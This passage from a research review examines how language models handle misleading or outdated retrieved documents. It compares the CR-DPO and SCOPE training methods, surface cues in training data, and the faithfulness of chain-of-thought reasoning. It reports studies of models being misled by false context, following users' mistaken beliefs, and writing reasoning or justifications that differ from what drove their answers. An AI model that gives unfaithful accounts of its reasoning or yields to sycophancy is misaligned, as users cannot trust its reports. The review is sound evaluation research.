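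Retrieval thus replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about 9% of all questions, and a wrong answer with a right one on about 10%. Perfectly choosing between the two sources would have scored 9 points higher than always following the passages. The 9% excludes questions where the passages led to a wrong answer that the model would have given anyway, so the share of misleading retrievals may have been higher.

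False statements may not have caused most of the errors in that study. About 70% of the passages did not directly contain the right answer, and some errors may have come from passages that were off topic or that the model misread. CR-DPO's tests use documents that plainly state a wrong answer, so they don't show how well it would handle these other problems.

Misinformation seems to be much rarer in ordinary search results. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators examined 458 queries with an average of 9.2 search results each. For 65% of the queries, the results differed in some way, such as by giving complementary facts, different opinions or information from different dates. Only five queries, about 1%, involved misinformation. The paper suggests that search engines push misleading pages out of the top results. The researchers chose the queries deliberately, so these figures are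 not natural rates either.

The risk is greater in a collection with a lot of misleading material. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025) built such a collection for checking claims. A search that returned one document found a misleading one for 21.3% of the claims, and a search that returned five found at least one misleading document for 44.8%. Retrieving more documents gives a system more chances to find both true and false statements.

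At an error rate of 1%, the plain prompt would beat CR-DPO on all six question sets. At 9%, CR-DPO would win only on RedditQA, by about 3.5 points, and would lose on TriviaQA by about 5. These comparisons assume that false documents are equally common for questions the model can and can't answer. They suggest reserving CR-DPO for sources with a known high error rate, such as unmoderated forums, and using the plain prompt for reliable collections. Augenstein's finding that conflicts are rare in real retrieval also favors the plain prompt.

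### True text that contradicts outdated knowledge

A model's knowledge can be wrong because the world has changed since its training. Columbia Journalism Review describes a test by *Wired* in which ChatGPT flatly denied the US capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro hours after it happened. That version's training data ended in September 2024. A model can firmly assert something outdated, which is a problem for any method that trains it to trust its confident answers.

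Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on 225 facts that changed after the models' training data ended, in *Retrieved but Not Read*. For example, they asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had replaced him five months earlier. The model searched once, opened none of the 18 results, and confirmed the outdated claim.

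Such errors were uncommon overall. When seven model configurations answered open questions from a fixed set of search results, 86% to 95% of their answers were right, excluding questions they declined to answer. But their answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when they read only the short extracts on the results page, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. Some of this gap may come from differences in the questions that led the models to open a page.

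A direct comparison on 50 sports claims gives stronger evidence that access to the page matters. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, accepted 14 of the outdated claims when it had to find the page itself and none when the researchers put the page in the prompt. Qwen3-8B, which is closer in size to the models that received CR-DPO and SCOPE training, improved less. It accepted 16 of 49 outdated claims when it had to find the page and 8, about one in six, when the page was in the prompt.

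To see what happens inside the models in such cases, Walters and colleagues gave them an outdated fact sheet and a current Wikipedia page about the same footballer. They converted the models' internal activity at each layer into a ranking of possible next words. In Qwen3-8B's failures, the new club ranked above the old club early in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the final layers. The page had influenced the model, but not enough to change its answer. The researchers did not intervene on these layers, so they have not shown that the late reversal causes the error.

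The order of the text may contribute. In a search session, the question comes before everything the model retrieves, and this order made GPT-4o mini harder to mislead. When Walters and colleagues repeated the full prompt after each page the models opened, they corrected 41 of 157 failed checks on fact sheets that contained one outdated line. CR-DPO's prompt also puts the model's own answer before the document, which may make the model less likely to change that answer.

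A model may accept news about an unfamiliar event more easily than a correction to something it firmly believes. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that developed SCOPE, compared these two cases in seven models in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They repeatedly asked each model, without evidence, whether a claim was true, and counted the model as confident if it always gave the same verdict. They then showed the model accurate evidence if it had been wrong, or altered evidence if it had been right.

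Llama3-8B kept only 30.0% of its confident, correct verdicts when shown altered evidence, and corrected only 30.8% of its confident, wrong verdicts when shown accurate evidence. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, kept 71.7% and corrected 40.8%. When DeepSeek-V3 was wrong but unsure, it corrected 67.0% of its verdicts after seeing accurate evidence.

The study also used 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that were too recent to be in any of the models' training data. The models were generally more willing to accept missing or newer knowledge than to give up a confident mistake. The hardest updates may therefore be those like the PayPal case, where the model has a definite old answer. This fits Augenstein's finding that text overrides changing facts less easily than permanent ones.

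Asking a model whether a news report is genuine does not solve the problem. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) showed four recent models genuine news passages from after their training. The models labelled 46% of the passages fabricated, with rates for individual models from 20% to 68%. CR-DPO teaches a model to compare a document with facts it remembers, but the model remembers nothing about events after its training. For those events, a missing memory should count for little, and a model that treats it as evidence against the document will reject true news.

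CR-DPO's pairs with true documents should help with outdated knowledge, and SCOPE has no equivalent pairs. Huang and colleagues could test the effect of outdated knowledge on CR-DPO more directly by separating the FreshQA results into permanent and changing facts. If the 21-point loss on true documents came mostly from changing facts, the model's confidence in outdated knowledge would be a likely cause.

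### SCOPE's results by type of source

The questions in MIST are new to the SCOPE-trained models, but MIST and the training data share the same four-version design. To see whether the improvement depends on one kind of misleading text, Sun and colleagues compared the correct-to-wrong rate before and after training for each apparent source. The figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Apparent source | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
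|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 60.9 | 30.4 | 46.2 | 21.2 |
| Retrieved document | 52.0 | 24.7 | 45.1 | 29.9 |
| Lecture note | 48.4 | 19.2 | 27.3 | 15.0 |
| Teaching assistant's note | 43.4 | 16.8 | 34.9 | 26.1 |
| Search snippet | 41.6 | 17.4 | 17.5 | 10.7 |
| Calculator note | 21.1 | 9.7 | 25.0 | 23.5 |
| Other | 17.0 | 9.9 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| Forum reply | 15.8 | 10.6 | 26.5 | 17.2 |
| User's belief | 14.3 | 6.8 | 37.2 | 24.7 |

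The rate fell for every source in both models. With Qwen3-4B, it fell by about half or more for seven of the nine sources, so the overall improvement does not come from one type of text. Authoritative sources still had more effect on the model's answers. After training, a false answer key overturned 30.4% of its correct answers, almost three times the rate for a forum reply.

Llama-3.2-3B's results varied more between sources. Its rate for answer keys fell by more than half, but its rate for calculator notes hardly changed. The nine sources share 1,000 questions, so each row covers roughly 100 or fewer, and small differences between rows are unreliable. The training texts were probably attributed to the same kinds of source, which would make this a check on consistency rather than a test on new sources.

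The models differ more clearly when the results are split by answer format. SCOPE cut Qwen3-4B's correct-to-wrong rate by a little over half on numerical, multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions alike. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rate fell from 28.1% to 10.4% on numerical questions, but only from 30.9% to 23.4% on multiple-choice questions and from 37.7% to 27.9% on yes-or-no questions. The smaller model seems to have improved most where it could recalculate the answer. Recalculating may help little with plain facts, which a model has to remember.

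### SCOPE on three outside tests

Sun and colleagues also tested the trained models on 300 questions from each of three existing benchmarks. GSM-IC adds irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, and GSM-Plus changes the wording or content of such problems. The third is a set of sycophancy questions, based on work by Sharma and colleagues, that checks whether a model repeats a user's stated belief instead of giving the correct answer. The table shows percentages, and higher is better except in the last column, which shows how often the model followed the user's belief.

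| Model and method | GSM-IC | GSM-Plus | Sycophancy set, accuracy | Sycophancy set, followed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 98.3 | 84.0 | 57.0 | 18.0 |
| Misleading-only DPO | 99.0 | 85.3 | 57.3 | 16.0 |
| Self-distillation | 99.3 | 86.0 | 58.0 | 19.7 |
| SCOPE | 99.7 | 87.3 | 60.3 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 80.7 | 64.0 | 53.0 | 14.3 |
| Misleading-only DPO | 90.0 | 63.3 | 51.0 | 13.0 |
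| Self-distillation | 72.0 | 55.0 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| SCOPE | 90.7 | 66.0 | 53.3 | 14.0 |

SCOPE had the highest accuracy in all six comparisons, but most of its gains over the untrained models were small. Its 3.3-point gains for Qwen3-4B on GSM-Plus and on the sycophancy set are each ten questions out of 300. The standard error of a single score is about 2 points on GSM-Plus and 3 on the sycophancy set, so either gain could be due to chance. The fact that accuracy rose in all six comparisons is mild evidence of a real but small benefit.

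Llama-3.2-3B's improvement on GSM-IC, from 80.7% to 90.7%, is too large to dismiss in this way. But misleading-only DPO reached 90.0%, which is only two fewer correct answers. So the gain does not depend on the correct-context and irrelevant-context pairs that distinguish SCOPE, even though GSM-IC tests how well a model handles irrelevant information. Training on misleading text may have taught the model to work through problems more carefully, regardless of the surrounding text.

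The last column shows that both models followed the user about as often as before on the outside sycophancy set. In MIST, SCOPE had cut the correct-to-wrong rate for a user's mistaken belief by about half in Qwen3-4B and by a third in Llama-3.2-3B, but the resistance they gained there did not clearly carry over to the new questions. Sun and colleagues see the steady rate, combined with the higher accuracy, as evidence that the models did not simply learn to reject suggestions. Another language model graded these answers, which adds some uncertainty to both columns.

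None of these scores separately measures how well the models use true text. Misleading-only DPO did nearly as well as SCOPE on GSM-IC with Llama-3.2-3B, yet the same model had lost 22 points in MIST when the context supported the right answer. A more useful outside test would give the model a true document containing a fact it doesn't know, because it couldn't answer correctly by ignoring the document.

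## Diagnostic tests: checking facts or reading surface cues

A trained model can reject a false text because the text contradicts facts the model learned in training, or because it has a *surface cue*, a feature of wording, style or source that was associated with falsehood in the training data but does not make a claim false. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these causes if the cue is still associated with falsehood in the test data. Texts that break this association can, such as a false claim in encyclopedic prose or a true claim in a careless forum post.

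### The argument from bare sentences

Huang and colleagues argue that CR-DPO taught Llama-3-8B to compare claims with its own knowledge, not to recognize superficial features of false texts. They point to its results on one of their six styles of false text, a single sentence containing the wrong answer. These sentences had no invented citations, no anecdotes and hardly any tone, so a model that judged documents by style would have few cues to use. The trained model still answered 76.7% of the questions correctly.

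But the model also scored 76.7% with no document, so it could have ignored every bare sentence without checking anything. Only a test with true sentences in the same form could rule this out, and the researchers did not run one. The RedditQA results are also consistent with a model that relies on proper passages and discounts anything shorter.

The premise is also doubtful because a model can react to bareness itself. In the published prompt for arguments that accept a document, both worked examples cite specific details from the document. One gives the name and date of a robotic arm, and the other gives a school's enrolment of 2,489. A model that learned from such arguments to look for detail would reject a bare sentence for lacking it.

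The result does count against the possibility that the model accepts every text except those with obvious signs of falsehood, such as invented citations. A better test would use the 41 RedditQA questions that Llama-3-8B got wrong without a document. If the model checks claims against what it has learned, it should accept many true bare sentences on these questions, since it has learned little that contradicts them. If it rejects sentences for being bare, it will keep giving its own wrong answers.

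### How cues enter the training data

For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, GPT-4o helped produce every false passage, while many of the true ones were taken directly from the web. If GPT-4o's prose is recognisable, a model can use that style to predict which passages are false.

Suppose GPT-4o wrote a fifth of the true passages. In a set with equal numbers of true and false texts, a rule that labels GPT-4o's texts false and all others true would be right for all the false texts and four fifths of the true ones, or 90% overall. Huang and colleagues don't report the actual share. When they asked the untrained Llama-3-8B whether its own TriviaQA answers were right, it was correct 73% of the time. GPT-4o authorship could therefore be a better guide during training than the model's confidence, and preference training tends to favour whichever fits the pairs better.

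RedditQA's false texts are posts written by people, so no single rule about machine-written prose fits all the training data. A model could still learn two rules, to distrust GPT-4o's prose and to distrust chatty first-person posts.

The researchers filtered words such as "fake" and "imaginary" out of the false passages. This filter removes the most obvious giveaways but not GPT-4o's phrasing habits, the length of its passages or how often it repeats the answer. It also leaves signs that someone wrote the text with the question in mind. For example, according to the trained model, the false Daley document mentions New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco as cities whose mayors did not serve for 21 years. There would be no reason to include this in an ordinary biography.

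Some traces left by the rewriting are real evidence that a document is false, not just surface cues. In one of the researchers' examples, a document says that London is the capital of France and lies on the Seine. Anyone who knows where the Seine is has good reason to reject it. But looking for such contradictions helps little against a coherent mistake, such as the Reddit post that gives the wrong number of refugees. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work showing that swapping names in a passage tends to make it implausible, whereas models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time.

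An easy check would be to train a simple classifier that only counts words and test whether it can tell the true passages from the false ones without the questions or answers. The classifier would contain no facts, so accuracy well above 50% would have to come from surface cues. Huang and colleagues report no such check.

MIST is better protected against surface cues. Its annotators had to give the correct and misleading contexts the same style and type of source, and about the same confidence. The irrelevant context had to be of similar length and could not mention a decisive number or either answer. An answer key is therefore right in one version of a question and wrong in another, so a model gains nothing by distrusting answer keys. SCOPE's training data follow the same design, but they don't force the model to check the text, because the preferred response is the same in all four versions.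 Sun and colleagues caution that resisting misleading text in matched prompts is not evidence that a model's written reasoning is faithful.

### A model that learned to call its answers wrong

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to label its own answers true or false, and their results are a reason for caution about what this kind of training can teach. The table shows how well the model judged its answers before and after fine-tuning, in per cent.

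| Question set | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Right answers accepted, before | Right answers accepted, after | Wrong answers rejected, before | Wrong answers rejected, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73 | 77 | 88 | 77 | 37 | 76 |
| PopQA | 65 | 76 | 88 | 57 | 47 | 89 |
| Natural Questions | 59 | 75 | 85 | 56 | 39 | 89 |
| FreshQA | 49 | 77 | 71 | 38 | 38 | 97 |
| RedditQA | 78 | 33 | 85 | 13 | 54 | 100 |
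| ClashEval | 52 | 21 | 57 | 12 | 51 | 99 |

After training, the model's accuracy on RedditQA fell from 78% to 33% because it labelled nearly all of its answers as wrong, although about 77% of them were right. The same training had improved its judgement on the familiar datasets.

The ClashEval figure of 21% is probably a mistake. If a share *p* of the answers is right, then

accuracy = *p* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

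For RedditQA this gives 0.767 × 13 + 0.233 × 100, or 33, as reported. For ClashEval it gives 0.193 × 12 + 0.807 × 99, or about 82. Calling nearly every answer wrong scores well on ClashEval because most of the answers there are wrong.

Averaging the last two kinds of figure gives a fairer measure, since a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. The model's average rose from 54.5% to 67.5% on FreshQA, which was new to the model, hardly changed on ClashEval, and fell from 69.5% to 56.5% on RedditQA. The training taught the model something about its own knowledge, but this carried over to only one of two unfamiliar datasets.

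The paper is inconsistent about whether this model was trained on RedditQA, but the model probably was not. If it had been, most of its RedditQA training labels would have been "true", and it would be unlikely to have learned to answer "false" almost every time.

Nobody has established why the model rejected its RedditQA answers. RedditQA is the only multiple-choice set of the six, so the format may have played a part. CR-DPO did not collapse this way when the researchers left RedditQA out of its training. Still, both methods train the same model to judge what it knows, on many of the same questions, and here that judgement depended heavily on the kind of question.

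### The trained model's argument about Daley

Huang and colleagues print the trained model's answer to the Daley question. The answer correctly gives Richard J. Daley's term as mayor of Chicago as 1955 to 1976, a total of 21 years, which is enough to answer the question. It then gives the term of his son, Richard M. Daley, as 1965 to 2011, a total of 22 years. Those dates are 46 years apart and would put father and son in office together for 11 years. The son took office in 1989.

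The total of 22 years is right even though the starting date is wrong. The model can't have calculated the total from the dates it had just written, so it probably recalled the number separately. In this case at least, the written reasoning doesn't show how the model arrived at what it says.

After misdating the son's time in Chicago, the model rejects the document for contradicting its account of that period. It also writes that the document "attempts to deceive". Nothing in the question suggests an intent to deceive, but the prompts used to generate the training arguments called false documents deceptive, and the model evidently learned to use the word.

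Before training, the model also wrote that the father served from 1955 to 1976, but it answered Philadelphia. After training, it reached the opposite answer from the same correct premise, so training changed how it used the premise. The model may now base its answer on the dates, or it may have become more suspicious of documents and use the dates to justify rejecting them. One transcript isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

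The examples the model learned from are not always sound either. One question in the prompts asks for the largest Catholic high school in America, and the document describes St. Francis Preparatory School as the largest *non-diocesan* Catholic high school. This leaves open whether a diocesan school is larger, but the sample argument cites the description as support for the school's size and concludes that the answer is correct. The filter on training arguments would not catch this error, because it checks only whether the argument ends with the expected answer.

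### Whether stated reasoning drives the answer

A model's written argument can be sound and still have no influence on its answer. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* when it reflects what produced the answer. Testing this requires changing the reasoning and checking how the answer responds. In the Daley example, one could change "1955 to 1976" to "1955 to 1966" in the model's own argument and let it continue. If the dates matter, its confidence in Chicago should fall.

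Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, who are not the group behind SCOPE, trained models to be more faithful by such tests. They used two families of test. One alters the written text, for example by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with meaningless filler. The other alters the model, making it unlearn the knowledge behind one step of the reasoning and checking whether its answer changes:

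score = (steps whose unlearning changes the answer) / (all steps)

For each question, the researchers sampled several pieces of reasoning. They made the most faithful one the chosen response and the least faithful the rejected response, then trained with DPO. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. They used three small models, with questions on science and logic.

Training for one text-based test improved the score on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on the science questions and 51 of 72 on the logic questions. So a model can become more sensitive to inserted mistakes without becoming more faithful by other measures. Training on the unlearning test improved scores on text-based tests more reliably, in 24 of 30 comparisons and 23 of 25. But the changes were small. On the science questions, training on the unlearning test raised the score on that test by about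 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Researchers could add the same selection to CR-DPO by choosing, among several arguments that reach the right answer, the one whose facts the answer depends on. The unlearning test suits the Daley question because a model that checks facts should lose its grounds for rejecting Philadelphia once it has unlearned when Daley was mayor of Chicago. But the experiments involved no misleading documents, so it is uncertain how much this selection would help with knowledge conflicts.

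A model can also tell the user something different from what it wrote while reasoning. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models questions the models could answer reliably, along with a text supporting a wrong answer. The models had to write a short justification and then choose an option. Only about a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. Gemini and two open models noted it substantially more often in their reasoning than in the justification, while Claude did the opposite.

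All five models kept the right answer more often when their justification mentioned the conflict. This fits the idea behind CR-DPO, which makes the model discuss the conflict every time. But the pattern doesn't show that mentioning the conflict causes a model to keep the right answer, because a model that is more confident in its answer is more likely to do both. Gemini and the Qwen model also sometimes mentioned the conflict and adopted the wrong answer anyway, as Llama-3-8B did with Daley before training.

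### Shortcuts in misinformation detectors

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven fake news detectors on 16 datasets to see what happens when a cue stops working. They arranged the training data so that false items mostly shared a feature, such as negative sentiment, while true items had the opposite one. In the test data they reversed the pairing. For comparison, they also trained each detector on a random sample of the same size.

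Two of the datasets, NQ-Misinfo and Streaming-Misinfo, are directly relevant to the argument from bare sentences. The researchers built them by turning questions and their answers into plain statements, and made the false ones by changing the answer, as in "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki". The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a detector built on DeBERTa, an older and much smaller language model.

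| Cue | NQ-Misinfo, random training sample | NQ-Misinfo, cue reversed | Streaming-Misinfo, random training sample | Streaming-Misinfo, cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 11.5 |
| Style | 46.7 | 0.0 | 97.8 | 14.1 |
| Topic | 82.1 | 69.2 | 48.9 | 71.1 |
| Predictability of the wording | 59.5 | 42.9 | 96.0 | 26.0 |

Accuracy fell in seven of the eight comparisons. In several it fell far below 50%, which means that the detector was following the cue to the wrong verdict rather than just guessing. So even short factual statements can carry cues that a trained detector will use. The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern, because some of the detectors trained on random samples were no more accurate than chance.

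The researchers also had Llama-3-8B rewrite all the texts to plant cues. When they planted differences in tone and then reversed them, the DeBERTa detector's average accuracy across the 16 datasets fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. Three methods designed to reduce bias did little better. When Llama-3-8B was simply asked for a verdict, its accuracy fell only from 58.8% to 56.4%.

That stability is only mildly reassuring for CR-DPO. The prompted model wasn't trained on the planted cue, so it couldn't learn it, and its accuracy was already low. CR-DPO does train Llama-3-8B on labelled true and false texts, as the researchers did with the detectors. But Llama-3-8B has already learned many of the facts, while the DeBERTa detector had little except cues to use. Nobody seems to have tested what a model with factual knowledge learns when both cues and facts are available.

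Wan and colleagues made detectors more robust by paraphrasing the training texts, summarising their factual content and neutralising their sentiment. A similar remedy for CR-DPO would be to have one model paraphrase both the true and false passages, so that GPT-4o's prose no longer predicts falsehood.

Style matters less to recent large models that have had no special training for the task. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, Lai (2026) asked four such models whether genuine news articles were fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly called entertainment stories fake 10.1 percentage points more often than hard news, and GPT-5.2 did so 8.8 points more often. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news, while keeping their claims the same, changed the verdicts only slightly and inconsistently.

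The bias therefore seems to come from the subject matter more than the tone. In a sample of the errors, models treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as less trustworthy in general. A test of surface cues that varies only the wording would miss this bias. Lai also describes an earlier study in which fake-news detectors labelled genuine articles fake after a language model had paraphrased them. GPT-4o's part in the CR-DPO data could encourage this kind of error.

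### Better answers with less use of the evidence

Training can also improve a model's answers while making them depend less on the document. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* when they used distillation from a larger model to train Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers.

The researchers changed a single fact in each paper, everywhere it appeared, so that the paper supported a different answer. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly from the original paper gave the same answer after the change, and called this *evidence bypass*. The table shows the percentages for QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing.

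| Training | Accuracy, original paper | Accuracy, altered paper | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Imitating answers | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| Imitating the teacher's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| Distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Distillation on paired papers | 51.9 | 42.7 | 25.9 |

Distillation raised accuracy on the original papers by 3.4 points, but it also raised the bypass rate, the share of questions on which the model kept its old answer despite changed evidence, from about 10% to about 19%. When the researchers deleted the evidence, the trained model correctly declined to answer 14.4% of the time, down from 22.0% before training. Paraphrasing the papers made little difference, so the problem was specific to changes in the facts that determined the answer.

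Bypass rose by about 20 points where Qwen3-4B most strongly preferred the original answer before seeing any paper, and by about 5 points where that preference was weakest. Imitating written reasoning also increased bypass more than imitating answers alone did, so training on reasoning does not by itself make a model pay attention to the evidence.

In this task the paper determines the correct answer, so keeping the old answer is a mistake. CR-DPO trains a model to keep its answer when a false document contradicts a fact it has learned, so the bypass rate can't measure failure there. Accuracy on ordinary documents can still rise under CR-DPO while their content has less influence on the answers, but nobody has looked for this.

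Xu and colleagues explain that if each training question comes with only one document, a model that reads the document and one that ignores it can behave identically. CR-DPO has this weakness because it uses either the true or the false document for each question. SCOPE uses both, but trains the model to prefer the same answer with each. The remedy in the last row of the table pairs each question with two papers that support different answers and trains the model to prefer each paper's own answer. This remedy recovered 66% of the accuracy lost on altered papers and kept 85% of the gain on the original ones.

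Changing the training data only partly solves the problem. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reports that simple fine-tuning on questions that combine stored knowledge with a counterfactual premise taught models shortcuts or damaged their knowledge. Some models ignored the context, and others relied on it too much. Training on counterfactual data from the start helped with such questions but could harm performance on ordinary factual ones.

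### An experiment that would decide

To find out whether a model checks facts, researchers would need to vary a text's style, its truth and the model's own knowledge independently.

1. Ask each question several times without context, and separate those the model reliably answers from those it doesn't.
2. Have one writer, human or machine, produce a true and a false text for every question in several styles, such as a bare sentence, a forum post and an encyclopedia article.
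3. Record how often the model accepts each text's answer, both before and after preference training.
4. Change one fact that the model can check, leave everything else alone, and see whether its trust in the text changes. As a control, paraphrase the text without changing any facts.

The next table shows the results expected from different strategies, assuming the model has learned to associate forum posts with falsehood and encyclopedia articles with truth.

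| Strategy | True forum post, answer unknown | False encyclopedia article, answer known | Checkable fact made false, answer unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust every text | Reject | Reject | No change |
| Judge by style | Reject | Accept | No change |
| Judge only its own confidence | Accept | Reject | No change |
| Check facts | Accept | Reject | Trust falls |

Only the last column separates a model that checks the text from one that only detects its own uncertainty. The document about Paul Caillaud, the French politician whom the model had mistaken for a football player, would make a good test. According to the document, he was born in 1917 and represented the Union for French Democracy from 1978. Changing 1978 to 1938 would not affect the style or the answer, but the party did not exist in 1938. A model that has learned this fact and checks the text against it should trust the document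 less. Because the answer is still right, the test should measure the model's trust in the document rather than its accuracy.

Another condition could use true texts that don't apply to the question, such as one giving the minimum wage for the wrong year. A model that compared such a text with its memory would find no error. Wang and colleagues asked six open models whether such texts applied, and the models correctly said no in 749 of 1,200 cases. Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3-14B was correct on 179 of its 200 texts, while Qwen3-32B was correct on only 91.

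Several studies have done part of this experiment, and Luo and colleagues came closest to varying style and truth independently. A model that did not know which answer was right wrote texts supporting both the right answer and a wrong one to questions on psychology, economics and health. The researchers rendered each text as a casual post, an encyclopedia-style article and a formal document. This design avoids the problem of GPT-4o handling mainly the false texts. But the researchers kept only the 86 questions that all five models could answer, and the test that recorded which answer a model adopted used only the false encyclopedia-style texts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model accepts a true casual post about something it doesn't know.

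Xu and colleagues carried out the single-fact edit, but they used papers that the model was supposed to believe and did not vary the style. MIST matches true and false texts for style and source, but strong models can work out the answers to most of its questions unaided. None of these studies tested a model trained with CR-DPO.

RedditQA would be too small for the experiment, because a percentage based on the 41 questions Llama-3-8B can't answer has a standard error of about 8 points. PopQA has 171 such questions among its 300, which would halve the error. Researchers could start from the data and code that Huang and colleagues have published.
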